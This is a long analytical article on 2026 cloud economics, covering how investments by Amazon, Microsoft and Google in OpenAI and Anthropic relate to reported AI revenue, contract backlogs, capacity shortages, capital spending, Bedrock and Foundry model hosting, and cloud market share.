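Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in the AI labs that rent computing from them. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* sets out the objection that a cloud provider is therefore financing part of the AI revenue it reports.

If a cloud provider buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends that money renting the provider's chips, the provider reports $10 billion of revenue. It doesn't record the investment as an expense, because it exchanged cash for shares. In effect, the provider has traded computing for shares, but it reports the same revenue as if an unrelated customer had paid.

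Some agreements explicitly link cloud companies' investments in Anthropic to the contracts under which it buys computing. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the time of the prospectus, according to EconoTimes, which cites Amazon's filing. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a computing capacity milestone under its contracts with Amazon. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares in March and agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing. Access to that financing depends partly on conditions in Anthropic's computing agreements with other companies, and Anthropic had drawn none of it by June 30.

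Amazon's deal with OpenAI is even larger. According to a GeekWire article reposted by PixelMind AI, the February 2026 deal paired a $50 billion investment with a $100 billion commitment to AWS.

Critics have made this point mostly about Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the writer Ed Zitron argues that much of Microsoft's AI revenue is OpenAI's computing bill presented as growth. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the bank KeyBanc, was less hostile but wanted to know how much of the money came from services sold to OpenAI and how much from Microsoft's investment.

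Microsoft's and Amazon's investments could cover only part of what OpenAI and Anthropic pay or have committed to pay them for cloud services. Over the whole life of the partnership, Microsoft had provided $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it promised OpenAI. If OpenAI had spent all of that money on Azure, it would have covered less than half of one year's payments. Amazon's $18 billion is about 16% of Anthropic's minimum commitment to AWS, or about 30% if the extra $15 billion is added to Amazon's total.

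A defender of the clouds can also point out that the clouds deliver the computing and that the labs have their own paying customers. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at about $100 billion a year in July, much more than the labs could be receiving from their suppliers' investments alone.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, so investors' money must have paid a good part of the bill, and the objection was a strong one. A year later, its revenue exceeded its computing costs by more than $7 billion, so it could have paid its 2026 bills to Amazon out of sales. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and its cash flow for the half-year was positive by $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

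The investments may still have influenced which cloud Anthropic chose, even though it could have paid another one. The shares bring little formal control, since Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes its strategic partners as the main holders of a class of stock without ordinary voting rights. But a cloud that offers $15 billion tied to computing milestones has an advantage over a rival that offers only computing. Some of AWS's AI revenue may therefore reflect Amazon's willingness to invest as well as the appeal of its service.

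Gains from the rising value of Amazon's and Microsoft's stakes in these companies increase net income but are not part of cloud revenue or AI run rates. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, Rijo reports. Microsoft gained $3.4 billion on OpenAI and $3.2 billion on Anthropic in the June quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* (2026).

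The labs' ability to keep paying depends on customers who have committed to much less spending than the labs have. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's firm commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Sean puts the amount Anthropic owes all suppliers in the twelve months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover those payments nearly twice over, but its contract with Amazon runs until 2036.

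## Contracts, capacity and spending

Anthropic's minimum commitment to AWS is part of Amazon's backlog of contracted revenue, which was $578 billion at the end of September 2026. That was slightly more than Alphabet's backlog and about $100 billion less than Microsoft's. Backlogs are better than run rates for predicting revenue over the next several years, but they also include many contracts for services other than AI.

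### What enters a backlog

If a bank commits to spend $500 million on AWS over five years and uses $100 million of services in the first year, Amazon books $100 million of revenue and its backlog from the bank falls to $400 million. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the March quarter counts only contracts that originally ran for more than a year, so a startup that pays month by month adds nothing to the backlog. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* describes a similar rule as of September 2025, which also excluded contracts that the customer could cancel.

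The bank's $500 million might equally pay for AI models or for databases and storage. Amazon's list of customers that signed new AWS agreements in the third quarter includes NATO, Verizon and the payroll company ADP, as well as OpenAI and Nvidia (Amazon). Amazon reports a single backlog figure that covers all of these contracts.

Amazon's long-term contracts had an average of 5.5 years left to run in March. If customers used them evenly, about $105 billion of the $578 billion backlog, or 18%, would become revenue each year. AWS's current run rate is $184 billion, so the backlog can't supply all of next year's revenue unless customers use their contracts faster than that. The largest AI contracts will probably start slowly, because they depend on data centers that Amazon has not finished.

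Google's backlog should turn into revenue sooner. Alphabet expected to recognize more than half of its $514 billion June backlog as revenue within 24 months, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the July call. Half of that backlog would average about $129 billion a year, above Google Cloud's run rate of $99 billion at the time.

### Three backlogs of similar size

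| | Backlog, September 30, 2026 | Growth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $578 billion | more than doubled in a year | mainly AWS |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 73% in a year | business customers, including office software |
| Alphabet | $567.7 billion | more than doubled in nine months | mainly Google Cloud, including TPU systems |

Amazon's $578 billion in commitments covers the whole company, though most of it relates to AWS (EconoTimes, *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan*, 2026). Microsoft's backlog is $99 billion larger, at $677 billion (Scott, *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition*, 2026). That backlog includes multi-year Microsoft 365 subscriptions, so the difference doesn't show that Azure has more cloud business under contract than AWS.

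Google's backlog grew most suddenly. Alphabet had $242.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to its annual report, and Google Cloud alone had more than $460 billion three months later (Alphabet, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026). Chief executive Sundar Pichai put the cloud backlog at $514 billion in July (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). The September total in the table covers all of Alphabet, so comparing it with July's cloud figure may slightly overstate the increase.

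*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that this total includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. The contract makes up only 3% of the backlog and is probably mostly for hardware, since Crux AI is one of the companies through which Google offers TPU systems.

### The share that rests on OpenAI and Anthropic

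In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion with AWS over eight years, on top of an earlier $38 billion commitment. The combined $138 billion equals 24% of Amazon's September backlog, and Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion equals another 19%, for a total of 43%. The two labs' actual share is somewhat lower if they have already used part of these commitments. It could also be higher, because OpenAI signed another agreement with AWS in the third quarter, and Amazon did not give the amount in its announcement.

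The backlog grew from $364 billion at the end of March to $496 billion at the end of June. Anthropic's contract could account for as much as $110 billion of that $132 billion increase, because Amazon and Anthropic amended it after March 31.

Very little of OpenAI's $100 billion commitment to AWS can have been included in the $15 billion AI run rate that Amazon announced in April. Under the agreement, OpenAI will use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, with use increasing from 2027 (Amazon). Spread evenly over eight years, the commitment would be worth $12.5 billion a year, or 83% of that run rate.

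The revenue also depends on Amazon's chips. OpenAI's contract and Anthropic's amended contract both include obligations about how AWS chips perform, according to Amazon's filing. If Trainium fell short, the labs might have grounds to pay less or take less capacity, though the filing doesn't describe the remedy.

Microsoft relies on OpenAI to a similar or greater extent. Hood told analysts in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion commercial backlog, or roughly $280 billion. If that amount has fallen only by the $25 billion or so that OpenAI has probably paid since then, OpenAI would still make up 38% of the September backlog. Anthropic's $44.9 billion minimum could account for up to another 7%.

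Google looks less exposed to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum is 21% of Alphabet's backlog, but any contract with OpenAI would raise the two labs' combined share.

### Why 2026 revenue partly measures supply

AWS, like CoreWeave, can grow only as fast as it installs capacity, unless it raises its prices. By October, its capacity was booked for all of 2026 and most of 2027, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026). Jassy had said in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027, and that demand for 2028 was already "striking" (Millward).

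Microsoft is also short of capacity. In October, Hood said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Some capacity that Microsoft expected from other companies had arrived late. The evidence for Google is less direct. Alphabet raised its 2026 spending forecast in July because AI demand was accelerating, and an analyst on the July call asked how it divides its supply of TPUs.

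Prices are better evidence of a shortage than the companies' own statements, because older chips normally get cheaper once a new generation arrives. Amazon said in October that short-term rental of its previous generation of Trainium chips cost more than in the first half of the year, according to 鲍. Ordinary processors are scarce too. Jassy wrote in his April letter that two large customers had each asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026 (Amazon). Amazon refused because other customers needed it.

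During a shortage, AI revenue therefore reflects how much computing each company ordered a year or two earlier more than which cloud customers prefer. A business that prefers AWS but can't get chips there may rent them from Azure, which adds to Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft's earlier start on building for OpenAI may explain part of its lead in the March quarter.

### From first outlay to first invoice

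According to Jassy's letter, Amazon spends money 6 to 24 months before it bills customers, depending on the component. It pays for land, power and buildings first, then for chips, servers and networking equipment when the building is almost ready.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Amazon starts building a $10 billion data center in January 2026. It spends $3 billion on land, power and the building over two years, and $7 billion on chips and other equipment in the second half of 2027. The data center opens in January 2028 with a customer who pays $300 million a month. Electricity, staff and other running costs are $50 million a month.

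| Year | Construction and equipment | Billed to the customer | Cash flow for the year | AI run rate in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | nothing | –$1.5 billion | zero |
| 2027 | $8.5 billion | nothing | –$8.5 billion | zero |
| 2028 | nothing | $3.6 billion | +$3.0 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 2029 | nothing | $3.6 billion | +$3.0 billion | $3.6 billion |

By December 2027, Amazon has spent the full $10 billion, but the data center has not yet added anything to the AI run rate. In January 2028, it adds $3.6 billion to the run rate, although Amazon may have signed the customer two years earlier.

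The equipment pays for itself by spring 2030 and the building a year later. Amazon expects chips and servers to last five to six years and data centers more than 30, so it could re-equip the same building several times without paying for construction again. Jassy said in July that servers and networking equipment break even in less than three years and that customers usually sign contracts for AI capacity that last at least five years.

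### Power and chips

Cloud providers often measure capacity in gigawatts, because electricity supply limits how many chips a data center can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025 and plans to double its total capacity by the end of 2027.

Amazon (2025) said in its October 2025 results that it had added 3.8 gigawatts of capacity over the previous twelve months, more than any other cloud provider. Nadella told analysts in July 2025 that Microsoft had added more than 2 gigawatts in twelve months, which gives Amazon's claim some support, although Microsoft's period ended a quarter earlier. Both figures include capacity for ordinary servers, so neither shows how much AI computing the companies added.

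Google's nearest equivalent is a dollar figure, the $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that Rijo lists as not yet started in September. Amazon had $106.3 billion of leases that had not yet started in March, though these can include warehouses and offices. Alphabet's $924.4 billion of purchase commitments is not directly comparable with Amazon's $103.8 billion, because Alphabet includes open purchase orders, while Amazon leaves out orders for normal operations that it can generally cancel.

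D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon said in October it was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that pace, it would install about 2.25 million chips a year. That number is hard to compare with a rival's because Trainium and Nvidia chips don't do the same amount of work.

Amazon values Trainium mainly because it lowers costs. Jassy expects the chip eventually to save tens of billions of dollars of capital expenditure a year and to raise the operating margin on inference by several percentage points compared with other companies' chips. He wrote that Trainium2 delivered about 30% more performance for the price than comparable chips, so work that costs a customer $100 on those chips would cost about $77 on Trainium2. Amazon would then report less AI revenue for the same amount of computing, so revenue understates AWS's capacity compared with a cloud that mostly rents out Nvidia chips.

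TPUs give Google similar independence from Nvidia, but Google's researchers also need them to train Gemini. That training, like Alibaba's work on Qwen, brings in no revenue from outside customers, although the chips add to Alphabet's capital expenditure.

Anthropic's agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and OpenAI has committed to 2 gigawatts. Together these could total 7 gigawatts, almost twice the capacity AWS added for all purposes in 2025.

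### Capital expenditure and free cash flow

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. The Alphabet figures in the table come from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and the Microsoft figures come from Herrera.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, 2026 forecast | about $220 billion | about $170 billion | about $200 billion |
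| Capital expenditure, July to September | $75.9 billion | $45.2 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | –$42.4 billion, twelve months to September | positive, forecast for the year to June 2027 | –$9.1 billion, July to September |

Amazon plans to spend the most, but its forecast also covers robots and satellites. In July it raised the forecast from $200 billion by about $20 billion because memory and other components had become more expensive, so the increase buys no additional capacity.

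The $75.9 billion Amazon spent in the September quarter is a poor guide to its yearly spending, because payments to suppliers can bunch in one quarter. Annualizing it would give $304 billion. Amazon had spent about $172 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $48 billion of the $220 billion forecast for the last three months. Either spending will drop sharply or the total will exceed the forecast.

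Amazon had positive free cash flow of $14.8 billion a year earlier. Cash from operations has since risen by $37.6 billion, but purchases of property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, have risen by $94.8 billion. Amazon has borrowed to help cover such spending, and its long-term debt grew from $65.6 billion to $119.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June.

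Spending is likely to rise again in 2027. Alphabet expects to spend about $300 billion, according to Gerut, while Amazon has said only that its spending will increase significantly.

### Amazon's spending beside its AI revenue

Amazon's $220 billion of capital expenditure is almost 15 times AWS's $15 billion AI run rate from April. Microsoft's ratio is 4.6, so Amazon appears to get about a third as much AI revenue per dollar of capital expenditure.

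The ratio is misleading mainly because it compares spending and revenue from different periods. Jassy wrote that much of AWS's 2026 spending would bring in revenue in 2027 and 2028, while the data centers behind April's $15 billion run rate mostly date from 2025 or earlier. Using July's $25 billion instead lowers the ratio to 8.8.

The two numbers also cover different things. Amazon's spending pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud servers as well as AI, and Microsoft's AI revenue includes software subscriptions. One year's revenue is a small part of what a data center can earn over its life. In the earlier example, Amazon spends $10 billion to gain $3.6 billion in yearly revenue, a ratio of 2.8, and still makes money.

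Comparing earlier spending with later growth is more informative. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025. AWS's run rate rose from $132 billion in September 2025 to $184 billion a year later, so Amazon spent about $2.50 for each dollar of yearly cloud revenue it added. Some of that money went to warehouses, and some of the growth came from older data centers, but the result is much closer to the economics Jassy describes than a ratio of 15 is.

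### Investors' worry and Amazon's answer

Amazon's shares fell as much as 7% in after-hours trading on October 29, even though AWS had its fastest growth in nearly five years. Alphabet's shares had fallen more than 11% the evening before, while Microsoft's rose. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) describes investors watching for any slowdown that might mean an AI bubble was about to burst. The analyst Luke Lango said Alphabet had a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand.

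Reported profits don't resolve the concern. Amazon's net income for the June quarter included $53.4 billion of non-operating income (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026, *Amazon postQ*), and a gain on an investment that Amazon still holds doesn't provide cash for chips.

Jassy responds that fast growth makes free cash flow negative for a time, as it did when AWS first expanded. This can happen even when every data center makes money. If Amazon started one of the example's data centers every January, each twice as large as the last, its yearly capital expenditure would stay at about 3.2 times its revenue from them, and free cash flow would be negative for as long as the doubling continued. But the cash flow would look the same if the newest data centers were never going to have paying customers, so negative free cash flow is weak evidence about whether the spending will pay off.

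The contracts are therefore Amazon's stronger argument. Jassy wrote in April that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity AWS would build with its 2026 spending. If servers break even in under three years, a five-year contract covers their cost with more than two years left. This depends on Amazon's own estimate of the payback period, and on OpenAI and Anthropic being able to pay through at least the first three years.

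## Model hosting and market share

Anthropic and OpenAI rent computing from cloud providers and also sell their models through them. At AWS, this hosting business serves far more companies than the giant computing contracts do. Amazon hosts models on Bedrock, Microsoft on Foundry, and Google on a platform best known as Vertex AI.

### How a request becomes revenue

Suppose an insurer uses Claude through Bedrock to summarize contracts. The insurer's software sends AWS each contract and the name of the model to use. AWS runs the model, returns the summary, counts the input and output tokens, and adds the charge to the insurer's ordinary cloud bill. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, because a model can process a text all at once but must generate its reply one token at a time.

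At hypothetical prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, summarizing a 4,000-token contract in 500 tokens would cost just under 2 cents. Summarizing a million such contracts would cost $19,500.

Who gets that money depends on who owns the model. If the insurer uses Claude on AWS, Anthropic gets the price minus Amazon's fee, then pays Amazon for computing. If it uses Gemini on Google's platform, Google keeps the full price. Some developers, including the Chinese lab Moonshot, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A cloud provider can run such a model itself and may owe the developer little or nothing, depending on the license.

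The insurer could also buy Claude directly from Anthropic, but one reason to go through a cloud is control over data. According to 鲍, Jassy said in October that Bedrock never shares customers' inputs or outputs with the models' developers. Amazon also sells services around the models, including web search for OpenAI's models and, in preview, a service for building agents that runs on OpenAI's technology (Amazon).

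### Which models each cloud sells

For years, Microsoft was the only large cloud that sold OpenAI's main GPT models. Amazon began offering two smaller OpenAI models with published weights in August 2025. The main models apparently followed in spring 2026, since MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists OpenAI models among Bedrock's additions as of April 29. They probably arrived too late to contribute much to the $15 billion run rate.

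Microsoft had added Claude to Foundry a few months earlier, in November 2025, when it also agreed to invest in Anthropic. By July 2026, Foundry offered more than 11,000 models (Microsoft). Most of them must be small or specialized, so the size of the catalog is a poor measure of what customers use.

The table gives the best-known models on each platform.

| Platform | April 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
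| Bedrock | Claude; OpenAI's models, newly added | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM 5.3 (October) |
| Foundry | OpenAI's models, Claude | OpenAI's models, Claude, Mistral, Grok, Microsoft's own MAI models (July) |
| Google's platform | Gemini, Claude | Gemini, Claude |

Customers can therefore buy Claude from all three clouds and OpenAI's models from at least two. Gemini is harder to get outside Google's cloud. Amazon's July additions included Gemma 4, a Google model with published weights (Amazon), but neither the July list nor October's includes Gemini.

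AWS and Microsoft now offer much the same leading models, so they have to compete more on price, speed and available capacity. In April, Amazon (2026) announced a collaboration with the chipmaker Cerebras that it said would give Bedrock the fastest responses available from large language models.

### Three kinds of usage figure

The companies publish the following figures for their hosting businesses.

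| Company | Volume or growth | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Bedrock) | Tokens up nearly 17 times in a year; Fortune 500 spending up nearly 7 times (October) | Hundreds of thousands (July) |
| Google (own models) | Nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through direct access (October) | More than 2,600 used at least 100 billion tokens in a year, and about 75 used at least 10 trillion (October) |
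| Microsoft (Foundry) | Revenue more than doubled in a year (July) | 100,000; the number using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year quadrupled (July) |

Only Google's figure gives a total volume. "Direct access" means customers' own software calls the model, so the count excludes use of the Gemini app. The rate was 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 (Google (2025)) and more than 10 billion a quarter later, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. It has risen about 4.6 times in a year.

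Bedrock's token volume grew much faster than Google's, but Amazon has not published a starting volume. To match Google's current 32 billion tokens a minute, Bedrock would have had to process about 1.9 billion a minute a year earlier, or 27% of Google's rate at the time. Google's count also includes only its own models, while Bedrock's includes models from many developers.

Microsoft's closest equivalent is the number of Foundry customers using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year. That number quadrupled, but Microsoft didn't disclose it. Google's similar customer tiers count tokens actually used over twelve months. A customer whose use took off last month could be in Microsoft's group despite having used far fewer than a trillion tokens over the past year.

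Customer counts don't measure how much each customer spends. A student who tries one model and a bank that runs its call center on Bedrock may each count as one customer. Foundry had 80,000 customers in October 2025, according to CIO Dive, so the count grew 25% in nine months. Its revenue more than doubled over a year, which suggests that much of the revenue growth came from customers spending more.

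### Why a token is a poor unit of revenue

If the insurer switched to a small model that cost a tenth as much, its million summaries would still use 4.5 billion tokens, but the bill would drop from $19,500 to $1,950. A platform's token count can therefore rise while its revenue falls. Many developers also charge less for the same model when it has recently processed the text or when the work can wait several hours.

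Google's 32 billion tokens a minute come to about 16.8 quadrillion a year. They would bring in $16.8 billion at an average of $1 per million tokens, or $4.2 billion at 25 cents. Both averages are plausible, so the token rate alone isn't enough to tell whether Google's direct sales of its own models are larger than Bedrock's.

Bedrock's own figures may also reflect lower prices. If tokens had risen 17-fold and spending 7-fold for the same customers, the average price per token would have fallen by almost 60%. But the token figure covers all customers, while the spending figure covers only Fortune 500 companies, whose use may have grown more slowly than that of startups.

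### What Bedrock's spending figures imply

Amazon has also published growth in customer spending on Bedrock, which is more useful here than token growth. MarketBeat reports that spending rose 170% from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Amazon said customers spent more in the following quarter than in all previous quarters combined.

Together, these two statements give a minimum for Bedrock's yearly growth. If spending in the last quarter of 2025 is indexed to 100, spending in the next quarter was 270. If spending was also 100 in each of the two quarters before that, the total for the four quarters through March 2026 would be 570. Spending in the June 2026 quarter was higher than that total, so it was more than 5.7 times the level of a year earlier. Spending was almost certainly already rising in 2025, which would make the multiple higher still.

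Microsoft said Foundry's revenue "more than doubled" over the same year. Bedrock very likely grew faster, because Microsoft would hardly have used those words for growth as high as Bedrock's 470%. Bedrock may have started from a smaller base, since Microsoft had sold OpenAI's models for years before AWS did.

The 170% increase also puts a rough upper limit on Bedrock's size. Growth since the previous quarter accounted for 63% of first-quarter Bedrock spending, while AWS's total revenue rose by about $2.1 billion over the same period. If Amazon booked all Bedrock spending as its own revenue and nothing else at AWS shrank, Bedrock spending was at most about $3.3 billion in the quarter, or $13 billion a year.

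The real figure was probably well below that, because the rest of AWS was growing too. If the rest of AWS grew 3% in the quarter, customers were spending $6 billion to $7 billion a year on Bedrock, or about $4 billion if it grew 4%. Customers may have spent more than these estimates if Amazon books only its fee on some sales. The estimates fit Jassy's description, reported by Millward, of Bedrock as the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history. They also suggest that Bedrock supplied less than half of AWS's AI revenue in the March quarter, and that much of the rest came from customers who rented AI chips.

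If OpenAI's models arrived in the spring, they can't have caused much of that quarter's jump. Claude is a more likely cause, since it was the best-known model on Bedrock at the time and Anthropic's sales were rising very quickly. By October, use of OpenAI's models on Bedrock was also growing fast, according to 鲍.

### Market share in cloud services

Synergy Research Group, a research firm owned by TechInsights, publishes the most widely quoted estimates of cloud market share. It calculates them each quarter after most large providers have reported results. The estimates cover rented infrastructure, platforms for building software and private clouds run for a single customer, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*. They include all spending on these services, not just AI. Synergy bases them on company results and its own estimates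 rather than a survey of customers.

Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives the shares for July to September 2026, when the market reached $168 billion.

| Provider | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

AWS lost share even though its revenue grew 39%, because the market grew 55%. Microsoft grew faster than AWS but slower than the market. ServerNews reports that specialized AI clouds are weakening the established providers, but the combined share of the three largest has fallen only from 62% to 61% so far. AWS lost more share to Google than to the specialized AI clouds.

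Synergy's definition doesn't quite match the companies' own. Google's 16% share comes to about $27 billion, while Google Cloud reported $30.7 billion. Some of the difference is probably Workspace, which isn't infrastructure, and Synergy may also leave out some TPU systems. AWS's 26% share comes to about $44 billion, compared with the $46 billion it reported.

Comparing one quarter's shares with the next is riskier. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) put the three companies' combined share at 67% for the June quarter, and the share fell to 61% the next quarter. Between those quarters, their reported revenue grew 14% and Synergy's market total grew 17%, which would lower the share only to about 65%. The rest of the drop probably comes from a change in what the figures include.

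Newcomers also make the market total harder to interpret. Synergy gives SpaceX 3% of the market and Anthropic 2%. Anthropic's share is about $3.4 billion, roughly a fifth of its revenue for the quarter, so Synergy apparently counts only some of Anthropic's sales as cloud services. Some of the $168 billion total is also counted twice, because Anthropic rents the computing behind those sales from other clouds.

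### AWS's share of AI spending

AI services bring in about a third of cloud revenue, according to Monitor's *Prihodki oblačnih storitev dosegli rekordnih 168 milijard dolarjev* (2026), a Slovenian article on the same Synergy release. That is about $56 billion of the quarter's $168 billion.

AWS's AI revenue for that quarter was between $6.25 billion and about $10 billion, if neither AI nor core revenue fell from the June quarter. That would give AWS 11% to 18% of AI cloud revenue, well below its 26% share of the whole market. To match that share in AI, it would have needed about $14.6 billion in AI revenue for the quarter, or a run rate of $58 billion.

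This comparison mixes two definitions of AI. Synergy may include databases, ordinary servers or other services that Amazon treats as core, and counting those would raise AWS's share. But AWS would need almost $5 billion of revenue from them in one quarter to reach 26%, even from the top of its range. AWS therefore probably has a smaller share of AI than of ordinary cloud services, where the same figures give it about a third of the market.

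### Jassy's case for many models

Jassy expects customers to use several models, which would favor a service that sells all of them. Millward reports that Jassy told analysts in October that six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years. He expected the models to differ in reasoning, coding, visual tasks, speed and cost, and many customers to combine several in one application.

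His example was software for building AI models. People once expected Google's TensorFlow to dominate, he said, but PyTorch is now much bigger. This is good evidence that an early leader can lose, but PyTorch largely replaced TensorFlow, so it is poor evidence that six to eight rivals will share a market. According to 鲍, Jassy said on the same call that the vast majority of developers already use PyTorch. If AI models followed that pattern, customers would move from one dominant model to another.

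Microsoft's customer data is better evidence for his view. The number of customers building with models from more than one provider grew fivefold between January and July 2026 (Microsoft). The clothing company Levi Strauss, for example, uses both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Foundry. Microsoft didn't say how many such customers it had, so they could still be a minority.

Microsoft's own software also mixes models. In the September quarter, 90% of Copilot queries used a mode that automatically picks a model for each task, according to Millward. Microsoft chooses the model in this mode, and users may not know which one answered.

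Amazon has an obvious interest in this argument. It develops its own Nova models, but included none of them in the Bedrock additions it highlighted in October. A developer with the only model customers wanted could sell it directly or demand better terms from the clouds. If several models are nearly interchangeable, Amazon can bargain with each developer, and customers have more reason to choose a cloud for its security, price or proximity to their data.

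### The case for owning a leading model

Google combines its own models with its own chips. CRN Asia's *Google's CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users* quotes Pichai as saying in October 2025 that Google was the only cloud provider offering its own leading generative AI models. He also said that products built on Google's own technology were improving its profit margins. Google doesn't have to share revenue from requests to its own models with another developer, and it can design those models and its chips to suit each other.

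Google's recent results fit this argument. Nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product line for businesses, and customers that already used it a year ago have more than quadrupled their spending, according to Haranas. Google Cloud's revenue has also doubled in a year, but that growth includes TPU systems and computing for AI labs, so it doesn't show how much Google gains from owning Gemini. Google also sells Claude, which suggests that even a cloud with a leading model would lose customers if it offered nothing else.

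Owning a model also brings training costs that hosting avoids. Google must keep paying to train new versions of Gemini, whether or not they beat competing models. If Claude falls behind next year, Amazon can sell more of OpenAI's models, although its investment in Anthropic would lose value.

Microsoft is trying to benefit from both approaches. Nadella said in July that "Models are an input", according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, and he told analysts that every model in Microsoft's system is substitutable. Microsoft is also replacing some outside models with its own. It says that MAI-Code-1-Flash matches GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost (Microsoft).

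A cloud therefore still benefits from owning a model when its customers use several. Suppose a company's software sends its hardest 10% of tasks to Claude and the rest to a cheap model. If the cloud owns the cheap model, it keeps all the revenue from the other 90%. Amazon can get some of this benefit from models with published weights, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, but so can any other cloud with enough chips to run them.

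### Could Bedrock become as large as EC2?

Jassy made his forecast for Bedrock before the recent surge in its use. In October 2025 he said that Bedrock would be as big a business as EC2 "in the long run", according to Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022* (2025). He repeated the comparison a year later.

Amazon doesn't publish revenue for Bedrock or EC2. EC2 revenue includes all of Amazon's chips revenue, so its run rate was above $20 billion in the first quarter. Bedrock spending was probably less than a third of that, if the estimate of $6 billion to $7 billion is right. At its growth rate in the first two quarters of 2026, Bedrock could have closed that gap within a year.

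EC2 is also growing, partly because AI labs rent Trainium servers through it. Bedrock depends on the same scarce chips, so when AWS runs short, each chip it uses for Bedrock is one it can't rent to Anthropic or OpenAI. But the trend within AI favors Bedrock, which sells only inference. According to 鲍, Jassy said in October that inference's share of AWS's AI revenue was still rising. How much of that growth goes to Bedrock depends partly on the labs, which can rent AWS's servers and sell their models to the same customers themselves.
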